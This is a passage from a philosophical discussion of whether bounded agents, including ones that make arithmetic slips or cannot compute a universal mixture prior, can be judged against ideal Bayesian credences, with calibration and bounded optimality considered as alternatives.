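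Daoust's example comes from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described a politically active woman called Linda to participants. About 80% judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This breaks the probability axioms, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose someone makes this mistake and learns from Tversky and Kahneman's paper that they reason badly about probability. They then trust their own judgements on such questions less and consult other people more. That seems sensible, and some responses would be more sensible than others. But an ideal agent never breaks the axioms, so it cannot know that it has broken them, and there are no ideal credences to compare this person's with.

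An agent adds up a long bill and gets $312. It knows that one in five of its long sums contains a mistake, so it has a credence of 0.8 in that total. An ideal agent with the same bill would have a credence of 1 if $312 is correct and 0 if it is not. The distance from 0.8 to either number does not show whether the agent has reasonably allowed for its own mistakes.

Daoust considers replacing the ideal counterpart with an ideal adviser, who knows the agent's faults but does not have them. But such an adviser would often recommend simple shortcuts instead of conditionalization, so following the adviser would not explain why the Bayesian ideal matters. One could also leave evidence about the agent's faults out of the comparison, but then it would not measure how well the agent allows for them.

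The objection does not apply to every case, since Daoust accepts that agents often have an ideal counterpart, as with the agent that had not seen the coin land. Where they don't, calibration is another possible standard. If about 80% of the totals to which the agent gives a credence of 0.8 are correct, its allowance for slips is about right. This test does not require asking what a perfect calculator would have believed, but, as with other uses of calibration, the agent needs a record of many similar sums to apply it.

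### When the ideal is an uncomputable mixture

These views have different consequences for the agent that did not know what program Q would do next. Its working credence in another 0 was 0.82, while its ideal credence was 0.98 if Q was about to print a 0 and 0.66 if not. With the universal mixture, the agent faces the same question about infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can answer it for all of them. The dispute matters most if the agent has adopted the mixture as a standard. An agent that has not done so either has the ideal credences already or was never trying to reach them.

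If "ought" always implies "can", the agent has no obligation to match the mixture in every case. But the principle doesn't supply another requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.82 to 0.5.

On Carr's view, the agent falls short of the ideal, though 0.82 may be the best it can do given its limits. But Carr's defence works better for the probability axioms than for the mixture, which depends on the choice of a universal machine. Carr allows that convention may select one set of standards from several that lead to the truth equally well. In that case, a theory that singles out one prior would belong partly to the study of limited agents, and an agent that chose its machine by convention would have a partly conventional ideal.

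Thorstad focuses on the reasoning behind the credence rather than the credence itself. The question is then whether the agent, given its speed and memory, should have run Q for longer before it acted. A faster agent might be irrational to stop at 0.82 even if a slower one was not. Bounded optimality sets a similar standard for the agent's whole program. Neither assessment requires knowing the mixture's value.

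Lopez-Wild's principle rules out the mixture as a norm, because no computable agent can bet according to it in every case. The principle also rules out requiring a prior that learns every computable sequence, since by Putnam's argument no computable prior does. It still allows the requirement that an agent have a coherent, computable prior over sequences, because an agent can meet it. But a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss also meets this requirement, and an agent with that prior never learns anything from the data.

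The agent can get some guidance from approximation, since a credence of 0.5 is too low whatever Q does. It can tell this because the small mixture leaves only two possible values for the ideal credence. With the universal mixture, many programs are still running at any time, and some may never print another bit. The agent can then rule out a credence only if it would be too high or too low whatever those programs did. Within the remaining range, it has no general way to tell whether further computation has brought it closer to the ideal credence.
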